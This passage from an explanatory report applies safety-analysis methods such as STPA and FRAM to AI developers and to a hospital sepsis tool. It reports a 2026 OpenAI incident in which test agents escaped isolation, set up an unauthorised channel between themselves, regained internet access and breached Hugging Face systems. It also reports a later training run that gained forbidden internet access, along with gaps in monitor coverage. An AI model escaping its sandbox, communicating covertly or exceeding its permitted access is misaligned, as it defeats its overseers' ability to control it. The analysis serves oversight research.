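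The researchers had no access to logs or staff, so "absent" in their table means absent from the documents they used. The finding still matters to regulators and customers who rely on those documents, because they can't check whether the responsibility exists, but they can't use it to estimate how likely an accident is.

A developer could close some of these gaps by publishing information that would hardly help an attacker, such as the job title of the person authorised to pause a model. Other information is more sensitive, such as how much of the agents' work the monitors cover or which agents are exempt from a sandbox rule.

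Carlucci and colleagues propose disclosure in two tiers. Public safety reports would contain combined or redacted figures, and a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contracted firm, would receive the full operational data in confidence. The public would depend on the auditor's competence and independence, so an analyst would have to add the auditor to the control structure and test it like any other controller.

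The researchers refused to rank their findings. They argued that estimating severity and likelihood requires incident histories, monitoring volumes and data on how much work reviewers get through, which developers have not made public. Numbers based on public documents alone would look more precise than they were. This is reasonable for outsiders, but it leaves a company with about 50 findings and no indication of which to fix first.

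### Late intervention and gradual drift

Carlucci and colleagues ran two companion analyses on a simpler model of the same developer. The first used STPA and had three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent. Among the unsafe control actions it identified was the safety team shutting down an agent only after the agent had produced harmful output.

The team may recognise the danger but have to wait for approval, or the warning may sit in a queue behind routine alerts. Automated systems may also pick up the agent's harmful code and pass it on before an engineer shuts the agent down. In that case, the time to act has to include finding and removing the code.

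The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 such scenarios, which they checked. They used a second instance of the model to group the scenarios into 35 types. They warn that using a model could have skewed which scenarios they considered, and they describe the results as candidates.

The second analysis used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which describes work as a set of linked activities. Analysts use FRAM to find ways that ordinary variations in these activities could combine to make a system unsafe, even when no single activity has failed.

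The clearest result is that safeguards meant to back each other up could weaken together as practices drift. The same policies shape how developers use agents, what the agents may do, how reviewers check code and when monitors raise an alert. Under pressure to work faster, staff might grant more exceptions and remove alerts that have never caught anything, and agents might write more code without any increase in the number of reviewers.

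FRAM also pointed to a sudden version of this problem. When a developer switches to a new model, the agents' behaviour can change overnight while the monitors are still tuned to the old one. The remaining two patterns make checks less independent. Agents' code gradually becomes part of the tests and examples that people use to judge later code, and reviewers who read an agent's explanation of a change may look for evidence that confirms it instead of judging the code afresh.

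These are hypotheses, because FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work and the researchers had only descriptions of how work should happen. They also assumed that nobody, including the AI agent, was deliberately trying to defeat the controls. To detect drift, they suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions, the time between an alert and an intervention, and the amount of code agents write relative to reviewers' capacity. These could be leading indicators, and a developer would need to collect them repeatedly, since a framework document shows only what the developer intended when it was published.

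### A missing link between teams

Researchers with access to a developer's staff can identify gaps in more detail. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three AI systems, including a text-to-image tool of the kind artists use to plan videos. For that case, they held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, a mix of people who develop such models and artists who use them.

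In Rismani and colleagues' control diagram, a responsible-AI analyst gives safety requirements for the training data to a product manager, who passes them to data scientists. The data scientists send no feedback to the analyst, who therefore can't tell whether the finished dataset meets the requirements. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the company may need a step in which someone approves the quality of the data.

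An approval step might not be enough by itself. The same study describes a scenario in which the analyst has too little time to review the dataset before the product launches. If the company adds a signature but no time for the review, the control diagram will look complete even though the requirement is still unmet.

The diagram represents text-to-image platforms in general, so it does not prove that a particular company has a gap, but it shows what public documents are likely to leave out. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately worked at a higher level, where the exchange between one analyst and a team of data scientists would not appear.

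In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) examined a single control loop, in which people supervise a process that contains AI, and listed ways it could fail. Their table links each failure to a characteristic of AI, such as working faster than its human supervisors or pursuing goals its designers did not intend. Analysts can use the table to look for the causes of a hazard or the effects of a characteristic.

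In one of Barrett and colleagues' scenarios, the controller has no adequate safety limits to enforce. Regulators may not have kept up with the technology, developers may disagree about the right limits, or each party may think that setting them is somebody else's job. The detailed model leaves out management and regulation, so it can't be used to identify which department should have acted. The framework is more useful once the responsibility map is complete, as a list of reasons why a named owner might still fail. Fillingham worked on both this framework and the June 2026 study, so the warnings about slow intervention in both are not independent findings.

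### Stopping the agents at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The report and press coverage of later pauses give some evidence of who could stop an AI system at a real developer, based on what feedback, and how quickly.

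| Date in 2026 | Feedback | Who responded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff | They advised that the test run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and monitoring raised another alert | Incident responders | OpenAI took the service offline that day; cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19–29 July | A third alert, followed by contact with Hugging Face | Incident responders, then teams across the company | OpenAI stopped the tests by 20 July and shut down a last version of the model on 29 July |
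| August | The incident itself, and early evidence about a new model | OpenAI | It paused frontier training |
| 20 September | A monitor flagged a training run within 15 minutes | A human reviewer | The run stopped about two and a half hours later; a wider pause lasted until 1 October |

On 27 June, the staff had received a warning and traced the activity to a particular test. They lacked an accurate process model, since they did not recognise how serious the activity was. OpenAI describes their response as advice, which implies that someone else could have made the final decision, but it does not identify anyone in its account of that day.

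Information also failed to move upwards. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised channel that agents had created to communicate with one another. Nearly six weeks later, when OpenAI repaired the affected service, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not understand its significance. Similarly, people at NASA had known about the O-ring problem before the Challenger launch.

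The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained internet access. The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI stopped the tests a week later. It is uncertain whether a stop on 27 June would have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI interrupted the activity on 5 July and the agents found another way out after the restart.

Shutting down the models took longer than stopping the tests. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all workloads using the family of research models involved. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model, and on 29 July it shut down another version it had since identified. A command to stop every copy of a model works only if the controller knows where all the copies are running.

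OpenAI acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, carried out an outside review, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the advice of 27 June, the response of 5 July and the shutdowns after 19 July, so the evidence on those decisions and the reasons for them comes mainly from OpenAI.

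### New rules and a second test

After the incident, OpenAI changed its rules for responding to alerts. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last rule requires staff to have a good reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI also said that it would "clarify decision rights" for these incidents, including who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart.

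The August pause was a slower and broader control. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities. The feedback included test results for an unreleased model, so the pause could prevent harm as well as respond to it.

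On 20 September, a model in training gained internet access that its task did not permit. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reported that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about another two and a half hours. About nine tenths of the total delay came after human review began, so faster detection would have made little difference.

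According to Exame, an automatic stop that OpenAI expected did not happen, which confused staff. This resembles the overlaps at NASA and in the constructed hospital, except that one of the controllers here was a machine. The delay was also far longer than the 30-minute limit in OpenAI's August rule, but that limit applies once staff have been paged, and Exame did not report whether this alert was serious enough to trigger a page.

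OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reported that OpenAI had first fixed weaknesses and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. OpenAI itself judged that the protections were good enough. Later that month, METR and Redwood said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*.

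In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company said its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a group of internal safety leaders, and overseen by a board committee. This wording does not specify which decisions must go to these bodies or whether either can overrule the managers. The reviews also take place between stages, so they do not establish who can withdraw a model that has already passed one.

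### Comparing the June findings with events

These events support the finding about a missing executor for a pause more strongly than they support the other findings. Carlucci and colleagues could not identify from public documents who had the authority to carry out a pause, and two months later OpenAI said that it needed to clarify this. OpenAI's wording suggests that the division of authority was unclear inside the company as well as to outsiders, though someone may still have held it.

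The evidence is weaker for the supposed lack of power to narrow deployment. OpenAI shut down models in July, paused training in August and September, and later held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Someone clearly had the power to make these decisions, even though the public documents had not named a controller for them.

Only indirect evidence supports the finding about rules with no author. OpenAI warned in its technical report that security gaps often arise when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. A person responsible for the rules as a whole would be better placed to notice such combinations, but OpenAI did not say that the lack of such a person caused the incident. It did say that some controls needed strengthening given what the models had proved able to do, which fits the FRAM pattern of safeguards adjusted to older models. Showing gradual drift would require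 measurements over a longer period.

The study's 21 rows include pausing a model as a control action but do not list restarting one separately. The restart on 7 July mattered at least as much as the shutdown two days earlier, because the agents regained internet access almost at once. An analyst should therefore add a requirement that someone with suitable authority approves each restart, based on evidence that the original problem is gone.

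Counting the matches calls for some caution because, with about 50 findings and 35 types of scenario, at least a few would probably fit any serious incident. The missing executor is a more persuasive match than most because the researchers had included it in their first main pattern before the incident happened. Even so, the matches come from one company, and its documents were among those used to build the generic developer.

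The study also missed a weakness in monitoring because of its scope. Carlucci and colleagues modelled agents that write code for the company, and they cited OpenAI's figure that its monitors covered about 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic. That figure did not measure coverage of the whole company. The Hugging Face incident began in a research test, and OpenAI later explained that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had focused on coding and much less on research.

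OpenAI has since extended this monitoring and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate after it knew what to look for. The alert would also have helped only if the team had acted on it, and the on-call staff did not act on an alert on 27 June.

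## Turning gaps into ranked risks

The hospital analysis found five gaps and the study of AI developers produced about 50 findings, but neither ranked them by importance. A manager with a limited budget can't do much with such a list. One of the hospital's gaps is that nobody re-checks updates. The manager also needs to know what could happen as a result and whether this gap matters more than the other four.

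### Writing a gap as a risk

The US Department of Defense writes risks as "if-then" sentences. *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), a master's thesis that Leveson supervised, gives an example about an aircraft wing. If the manufacturer cannot give the wing's skin the expected properties, because the process is hard to control, then the wing will be 400 pounds heavier or the aircraft less manoeuvrable. The sentence contains a condition, a cause and a consequence that an engineer can check. A common mistake is to write down something that is already true, which the department calls an issue rather than a risk.

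A gap is an issue in this sense. To turn it into a risk, the analyst can borrow the form that Leveson and Thomas use for unsafe control actions, which names the controller, the action, the way in which it is unsafe, the context and the hazard. With the loss added, it becomes:

*controller + missing or unsafe action + context → hazard → loss*

The context matters most, because installing an update is normally harmless and becomes unsafe only if the update has made the model worse for this hospital's patients. The table gives one statement for each gap. In all five, the resulting hazard is that the tool stays in use while it misses more sepsis patients than the hospital has agreed to accept, and the loss is that patients die or are injured because staff treat their sepsis too late.

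| | Controller | Missing or unsafe action | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Informatics team | Installs an update that nobody has tested on local patients | The update has made the model worse for those patients |
| G2 | Board | Does not overrule the AI committee | The committee is ignoring a real fault, and staff have no known way to tell the board |
| G3 | Vendor and informatics team | Do not measure how many sepsis patients the tool misses | The number has risen |
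| G4 | AI committee | Suspends the tool too late | Nurses suspect a fault just after a monthly meeting |
| G5 | Informatics team | Does not pass reports of missed patients to the vendor or the FDA | The fault is in the vendor's model |

The form requires a controller, but nobody owns the requirements behind G1 and G2. In such cases, the analyst can name the controller whose ordinary behaviour becomes dangerous without the missing check. Naming the informatics team in G1 doesn't mean the team is to blame or that it should test updates.

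Some gaps need a second statement. An update might also produce many more false warnings, and G1 would then lead to another of the hospital's hazards, which is that staff stop responding.

### Merging risks that share a cause

An analysis of a large organisation can produce hundreds of risk statements, many of them near-duplicates, as one did at NASA. The analyst can shorten the list by merging risks that share a cause. To check whether two risks share a cause, the analyst can ask whether one change would remove both.

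G3 and half of G5 pass this test. Both exist because the hospital's contract does not specify which data each side must send to the other. If the hospital had to send the vendor its list of sepsis diagnoses, the vendor could measure the tool's sensitivity and see which patients the tool had missed. The other half of G5 exists because staff did not recognise a possible device failure, and so did not report the missed patients to the FDA. A new contract would not change that.

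G1, G3 and G4 should stay separate even though one accident could involve all three. For example, a faulty update could go live, nobody measures the damage, and the committee takes a month to act. Closing any one of these gaps would leave the other two open. Merging by hazard would be worse, because all five gaps lead to the same hazard and the hospital would be left with a single entry.

Gregorian and Yoo suggest grouping scenarios by unsafe control action, by a narrower version of the hazard, or by the resources needed to deal with them. Grouping by resources is useful for a manager who has to divide a budget. Carlucci and colleagues grouped theirs by mechanism, such as "procedural delay", where the controller knows what to do but has to wait for a decision, and "feedback missing or delayed". G4 would fall under procedural delay, and G3 and G5 under missing or delayed feedback. Grouping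 by mechanism suggests what kind of remedy to look for, but it can put risks with different owners under one heading. The original statements should stay on file beneath any merged entry so that nobody closes the entry after fixing only part of it.

### Ranking by urgency or on a matrix

The simplest way to order the risks is by deadline, as the NASA group did with its three classes. The sepsis vendor has issued four updates in two years, so the next is probably due within about six months. That gives the hospital a deadline for dealing with G1, but G2 has no obvious one. Ordering by deadline also doesn't account for how much harm each gap could do.

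A risk matrix is meant to show this by combining severity with likelihood. The version below comes from the US military standard MIL-STD-882E.

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Probable** | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| **Occasional** | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| **Remote** | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
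| **Improbable** | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

*Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles* (Rising and Leveson, 2018) gives the standard's definitions in full. A catastrophic event could kill someone, while a negligible one could at most cause an injury without any lost working days. A probable event will happen several times in the life of an item, an occasional one is likely to happen at some point, and a remote one is unlikely but possible.

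### The case against the matrix

One mathematical objection is Cox's (2008) finding, in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. For example, the table above gives the same rating to a fatal event that is likely to happen once and one that happens constantly.

A matrix can also reverse the order of two risks. In a simpler matrix, probability and severity might each run from 0 to 1, with a risk rated low if both numbers are below 0.5 and medium if only one is. A risk with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.1 is medium, and a risk with 0.4 for both is low. Multiplying the numbers gives an expected harm of 0.07 for the medium risk and 0.16 for the low one, so the matrix ranks the smaller risk higher. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example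 from Cox in which an earlier edition of the military standard produces such a reversal.

In both of these invented risks, probability and severity add up to 0.8. For risks that follow this pattern, every medium risk has a lower expected harm than every low one, so a manager would do better choosing at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, which is common in safety work because minor problems happen often and disasters rarely.

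A second objection, which Leveson makes in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), is that nobody can accurately estimate the matrix's likelihoods for a new system, because records describe older designs used in different conditions. Gregorian and Yoo cite the batteries of the Boeing 787. Boeing predicted one failure in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries caught fire within the first 52,000 hours. Two fires are too few to establish a rate, but if they were typical, the actual rate was nearly 400 times the predicted one.

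Leveson's examples come from military projects. The official assessment of an upgraded Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as improbable, partly because the hardware had backups. Backups help when a part wears out, but not when both copies have the same design error. A naval vessel also went into service after an official risk assessment and hit a nuclear submarine within two months. Leveson says the accident sounds like a scenario in an STPA analysis that the project had ignored. She calls this evidence anecdotal and knows of no scientific evaluation of how accurate risk matrices are, so the cases show that some official estimates were badly wrong but not how often this happens.

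She also draws on psychological research into how people judge risk. People tend to think an event is unlikely if they can't easily imagine a cause, and they underestimate slow, cumulative changes. Both habits would lead an analyst to rate drift too low.

Rising and Leveson make the most damaging criticism for gap analysis. They point out that a preliminary hazard analysis, which engineers often use for early ratings, assumes that the safety controls are in place. If the hospital rated the risk of a faulty sepsis tool on the assumption that somebody monitors it, the rating would be reassuringly low, even though the analyst found in G3 that this monitoring is missing.

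### Why managers still want a likelihood

A manager who decides which of two gaps to fix first is already guessing how likely each failure is. If the hospital pays for better monitoring before it sets up a new complaints procedure, it presumably believes that undetected faults are more common than ignored complaints. Writing the estimate down at least lets colleagues challenge it.

Gregorian and Yoo interviewed 23 people involved in defence projects, including safety engineers, programme managers and contractors. Some valued the risk matrix because everyone understands it and it helps senior managers focus on the largest risks. But interviewees also described colleagues who filled in risk assessments only to meet a requirement, or prepared briefings to "make the boss happy". Organisations working on the same project could also mean different things by "low probability". Common definitions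 would help with that inconsistency, but a better formula would not stop people from preparing assessments and briefings just to satisfy a requirement or a manager.

Leveson would also keep the matrix, but she would rate hazards instead of individual component failures and judge likelihood by how strongly the system's controls can act on the causes of each hazard. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what counts as evidence of likelihood. It makes sense for an organisation to use relevant counts, such as the number of updates a year, when it has them, but it is harder to know what to do when it has none.

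### Scoring safeguards instead of likelihood

Leveson ranks controls from strongest to weakest. The strongest eliminate a cause through design, and the next strongest make it rarer. Controls that detect the problem and respond to it rank below these, and training and procedures rank last. Her group had used a similar idea when NASA was comparing hundreds of designs for future crewed missions. No such mission had flown, so experts rated how effectively engineers could mitigate each hazard and at what cost.

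Gregorian and Yoo turned the ranking into a procedure with five steps:

1. Complete an STPA and treat each scenario that could lead to a loss as a risk.
2. Rate the severity of each risk without any safeguards.
3. Propose safeguards.
4. Score how effective the safeguards are, and rate the severity again with them in place.
5. Plot each risk on a grid, with effectiveness in place of likelihood.

A design change that makes the cause rarer scores 3, detection with a response scores 2, and training or procedures score 1. The analyst adds the scores for the different kinds of safeguard, so the maximum is 6. For example, equipment that detects and extinguishes an engine fire scores 2, and training the crew raises the total to 3. A second safeguard of the same kind adds nothing, because Gregorian and Yoo thought any number for its extra effect would be a guess. If the safeguards remove the cause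 entirely, the analyst records the risk as eliminated.

This procedure gives managers a list of possible actions as well as ratings, and engineers can use it before they have a detailed design. Gregorian and Yoo acknowledge that the even steps between scores are a simplification. In the example above, detection and training together score the same as a design change, but no data support that equivalence. They also warn that people may adjust the scores to avoid an awkward result, so they recommend that one group score the safeguards and another rate the severity.

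A more basic flaw in the severity formula is that adding a safeguard can make a risk look worse. Severity runs from 1 for catastrophic to 4 for negligible, and the analyst averages the safeguards' values and rounds down. Gregorian and Yoo discuss a mountain path where a hiker could fall to their death. A safety net alone would reduce the severity to 4. A guard rail makes falls rarer but no less severe, so its value is 1. With both, the average is 2.5, which rounds down to 2, or critical. The effectiveness score stays at 3 because both are design changes, so adding the guard rail to the net makes the path look more dangerous. Taking the best severity value that the safeguards achieve together would avoid this.

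Likelihood still matters when risks are ranked by the effectiveness of their controls instead. A good safeguard against a daily danger may leave more harm than a weak safeguard against a very rare one. Leveson accepts that her approach assumes stronger controls make a hazard less likely, but considers this assumption better than inventing probabilities.

The scores are also hard to use for ranking gaps because they describe safeguards that an organisation could add. Until it adds some, every risk scores 0 and can be ranked only by severity.

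### Ranking from the control structure

An analyst can instead rank gaps by looking at the controls that exist now, using three questions:

1. How severe is the worst likely loss?
2. Does another controller have the information and power to cover the gap?
3. Can harm exceed the accepted limit before anyone detects the problem and stops it?

The third question applies the time inequality from the Vioxx case. It matters particularly for AI because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, mistimed control actions may be hard to correct when an AI system works faster than the people controlling it.

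The analyst can answer all three questions from the responsibility map and the tests of each controller, without estimating how often anything happens. Leaving out frequency is also the method's main weakness, because a gap that matters once a century can rank as high as one that matters every month.

### Ranking the hospital's five gaps

Applying the matrix and the structural questions to the invented hospital shows how much the choice of method matters. The inputs below are also invented.

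For the matrix, suppose the hospital will use the tool for another five years. At two updates a year, it will install ten. If one update in ten makes the tool much worse, the hospital can expect one fault from updates. Suppose two more faults will come from other causes, such as a change in how staff record symptoms, for a total of three.

The standard describes its likelihood levels in words, so an analyst has to choose the numerical boundaries. Here, an event is probable if the hospital expects it at least twice in the five years, occasional from 0.5 up to 2 times, and remote from 0.05 up to 0.5 times. All five risks are rated catastrophic because sepsis can kill. Leveson warns that worst-case assessments tend to give every event a high severity, so the ranking depends on likelihood.

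| | Assumption | Expected number in five years | Likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | One update in ten is faulty | 1 | Occasional | High |
| G2 | The committee ignores one fault in 30 | 0.1 | Remote | Serious |
| G3 | Nobody measures the effect of any fault | 3 | Probable | High |
| G4 | Staff suspect one fault in three but have to wait for a meeting | 1 | Occasional | High |
| G5 | One fault in ten persists because the vendor hears of it from nobody else | 0.3 | Remote | Serious |

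G1, G3 and G4 tie for first place, although the hospital expects G3 to matter three times as often as the other two. The matrix ratings don't show this difference, so an analyst who has such estimates should list them beside the ratings.

For the structural ranking, suppose the hospital will accept no more than five extra missed patients from any one fault. The April update in the earlier example caused the tool to miss 20 more patients a month, so the extra misses would pass this limit in about a week. Severity is again the same for all five gaps, so the analyst sorts them first by whether another controller covers them and then by time.

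| | Does another controller cover the gap? | Can the gap let harm pass the limit before anyone stops it? | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | No; the vendor tests updates on its own data | Yes | 1 |
| G2 | Partly; staff can write to the board, but several nurses did not know this | Yes | Joint 2 |
| G3 | Partly; staff report some of the missed patients | Yes | Joint 2 |
| G4 | Partly; the head of the informatics team would switch the tool off without authority | Yes; the delay can reach 32 days | Joint 2 |
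| G5 | Yes; the committee gets the same reports and can suspend the tool | No; the wards can work safely without the tool during a repair | 5 |

The two methods disagree most about G2, the missing complaints route. It ties with the lack of monitoring in the structural ranking but falls in the lower group on the matrix, because the hospital expects the committee will rarely ignore a real fault. A manager would have good reason to ask for a likelihood estimate here.

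### Changing one assumption

Now suppose that only one update in 100 is faulty. The expected number of faulty updates falls from 1 to 0.1, and the total number of faults from 3 to 2.1. G3 and G4 remain High, with expected numbers of 2.1 and 0.7. G1's likelihood falls to remote, and its risk drops to Serious, the same rating as G2 and G5.

The hospital can't tell which rate is right. Nobody tested the four past updates, so it doesn't know whether they were harmless. Without those tests, the analyst lacks the data needed to rank the gap. Even if all four updates were harmless, that would prove little, since it would happen about 66 percent of the time at the higher rate and 96 percent at the lower one.

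The structural ranking does not depend on the rate of faulty updates, but it does depend on which patients the analyst counts. The committee's power to suspend the tool protects only patients at its own hospital. If the analyst also counts patients elsewhere who depend on the same model, nobody at this hospital can cover G5, and harm may pass the limit before the vendor hears of the fault. In that case, G5 rises from last to joint first.

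Carlucci and colleagues faced a similar choice and defined losses from the AI developer's point of view, though they acknowledged that this appears to understate the stakes. For example, the theft of a model is a loss of intellectual property to the developer, but for society it could mean that the model spreads without control.

The table brings the four rankings together, with "=" for a shared position.

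| | Matrix | Matrix with fewer faulty updates | Structure | Structure with other hospitals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 1= | 3= | 1 | 1= |
| G2 | 4= | 3= | 2= | 3= |
| G3 | 1= | 1= | 2= | 3= |
| G4 | 1= | 1= | 2= | 3= |
| G5 | 4= | 3= | 5 | 1= |

No ranking from one to five holds under all these changes. The analyst can say fairly firmly that G3 and G4 belong together and that neither should rank below G2. G1 is first or joint first in three of the four columns, so there is a reasonable case for grouping it with them. The evidence is not enough to say whether G1 or G3 is more important.

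Another reason to treat G1, G3 and G4 as a group is that the importance of each gap depends on whether the other two are still open. An untested update is much less dangerous if somebody notices the damage the next day and can switch the tool off. Leveson criticises risk assessments that rate failures one at a time, because several failures that look minor separately can be dangerous together. The analyst should therefore rank the three gaps again after any repair.

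Evidence could settle G1's uncertain position, for instance if the vendor ran its past updates on the hospital's stored records. G5's position is also uncertain, but it depends on how much responsibility the hospital's managers decide to accept for patients elsewhere, which no test can determine. The report should state each assumption beside the position it affects.

### When to decline to rank

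Analysts should not rank findings when plausible inputs could put most of them anywhere on the list. Carlucci and colleagues, who left their findings unranked, explain why numerical risk models don't yet work for loss of control over AI. For cyberattacks, analysts have a standard way to divide an attack into steps, and they can estimate each step from decades of records. Loss of control has no established set of steps, no catastrophic case from which to calculate a rate, and no mature test of how likely a model is to misbehave. Analysts can study the break-in at Hugging Face, which was a serious incident, but they can't estimate a rate from it alone.

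Legal duties do not belong in a ranking. The hospital must report deaths and serious injuries that the tool may have contributed to, so it cannot postpone the FDA half of G5 because the gap ranked fifth. Ranking is also unnecessary if the order won't affect what anyone does. If all five repairs were cheap and quick, the hospital could make them all without ranking them.

If the analyst declines to rank the gaps, managers will still choose where to start, perhaps with whatever is easiest. The analyst can reduce this problem by listing the data needed to rank them and who holds those data. An AI developer already holds the operational data that Carlucci and colleagues lacked, so its staff may be able to rank findings that outsiders cannot.

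## Turning ranked risks into recommendations

Based on the ranking, the hospital has three gaps to close first: nobody re-checks updates (G1), nobody measures how many sepsis patients the tool misses (G3), and suspending the tool can take a month (G4). The analyst now has to recommend changes. A recommendation, like a duty on the responsibility map, can fail because the person who receives it lacks the authority, information or time to act on it.

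### What a complete recommendation contains

After a gas release at an industrial plant, the official report recommended reinforcing the operators' duty to respond to alarms. Leveson criticises this advice because it ignores why the operators took 31 minutes to sound the evacuation horn. Earlier gas alarms had turned out to signal only minor releases. The alarm could not show a concentration above 25 parts per million, so the control room operator could not know how bad this release was. No written procedure set out which alarms called for an evacuation. Leveson's suggestions include giving the operators better readings of the valve's position, the flow into the tank and the liquid level.

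"Strengthen oversight of the sepsis tool" has the same weakness. It doesn't assign anyone a task, and the hospital could claim to have followed it after one extra meeting. To repair a control loop, a recommendation has to supply what the loop is missing. The table does this for G3.

| Part | Recommendation for G3 |
|---|---|
| Controller | The head of the informatics team |
| Action and authority | Count each week how many sepsis patients the tool missed; a new contract clause lets the team demand the vendor's list of warnings |
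| Feedback | The vendor's list of warnings and the hospital's sepsis diagnoses |
| Time limit | A result two days after each week ends; if the tool missed seven or more patients, a call to the senior doctor on duty that day |
| Assumption | Doctors record a sepsis diagnosis within two days |
| Leading indicator | The share of diagnoses that doctors record later than that rises above one in ten |

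The limit of seven is a compromise. The invented hospital has about 12 sepsis patients a week, and at its usual sensitivity of 70 percent the tool misses three or four of them. By chance alone, it would miss seven or more in about 4 percent of weeks, which means about two false alarms a year. After a fault like the April update, with sensitivity down to 30 percent, it would miss seven or more in about 88 percent of weeks. A limit of six would raise that to 96 percent but cause about six false alarms a year. (These figures assume that the tool's success with one patient does not affect its success with another.)

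Somebody also has to check that the owner carries out the recommendation. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) gives the example of Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which released a toxic gas in 1984 in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Two years earlier, an audit had found that many of the plant's safety devices did not work or were inadequate, and had noted most of the practices that led directly to the accident. Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone corrected them. The hospital's board could ask for the first three months of weekly results, which would be better evidence than a note that the work is complete.

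### Choosing between remedies

Remedies follow much the same order as the ranking of controls by strength: removing the hazard comes first, then making it less likely, stopping it from causing a loss, and limiting the damage. The hospital has an option of each kind for a faulty update:

1. It could refuse all updates.
2. It could test each update on local records before installing it.
3. It could detect the fault and switch the tool off while nurses check patients by hand.
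4. It could search the records after a fault for patients whom staff overlooked, and treat them.

The option at the top of the list isn't always the best. Refusing updates would also keep out the vendor's repairs, and an old version can perform worse if the hospital's patients or record-keeping change. Giving up the tool entirely would end faulty updates, but staff might then recognise sepsis later. The analyst should therefore choose the first option on the list that doesn't create a hazard as serious as the one it removes, which in this case is testing. The hospital still needs the third and fourth options, because a test can miss a fault.

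The analyst also has to choose between changing a policy and changing the structure. A policy change has an existing controller use its present powers and information differently, while a structural change adds a controller, a power or a channel for information. In Leveson and Thomas's examples, a company that supervises its contractors poorly may only need to assign supervision to the manager who already deals with them. A company whose technical decisions depend too much on the project manager needs an independent authority, new lines of communication and a procedure for settling disputes.

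Policy changes are cheaper, so organisations are likely to prefer them, but they can't replace a missing link. Reminding the informatics team to monitor accuracy would achieve nothing while only the vendor has the list of warnings. Leveson describes a similar mistake with channels for reporting problems. When staff don't use a channel, investigators often recommend more training. If they asked a few questions, they would often find that the channel is awkward and slow, and that redesigning it would help more.

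### Indicators based on assumptions

Every remedy depends on assumptions about how people will behave. Before the collision over Überlingen, the designers of the onboard collision-avoidance system assumed that airlines would train pilots to obey it when it contradicted the air traffic controller. Leveson reports that one airline had not done so for a long time, and that apparently nobody was checking.

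Leveson derives leading indicators from the assumptions behind a particular system's controls. Many companies instead use general measurements, such as the maintenance backlog, hoping these will reveal growing danger. NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 measurements a month just before the loss of Columbia, and none of them helped to predict it.

For each indicator, Leveson records the assumption, how to check it, when to check it, and what to do if it no longer holds. In her example, the assumption is that NASA's Independent Technical Authority assesses safety decisions independently. This would no longer hold if slow reviews led engineers to bypass the Authority. The indicator is a rise in the time the Authority takes to review and approve requests. Somebody collects these times, and a significant rise leads to a review of the causes, followed by changes to bring the times down.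 NASA could then act before many engineers had started to bypass the Authority. The concern about its independence was realistic, since Leveson and Thomas report that the Government Accountability Office later documented a gradual weakening.

To decide which assumptions to monitor, Leveson asks whether each one could plausibly fail during the system's life, not how likely it is to fail. This avoids invented probabilities, but almost any assumption about people could fail at some point, so the list can become very long. To keep it manageable, she gives priority to indicators tied to the most severe hazards. Good design can also enforce some assumptions without monitoring, and others need checking only after a particular event, which she calls a signpost. For the hospital, a change of record system would be a signpost because it could alter the data the sepsis tool receives.

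She also wants organisations to decide in advance how they will respond, because people tend to explain away signs of trouble once they appear. For the same reason, the person who watches an indicator may need to come from outside the project.

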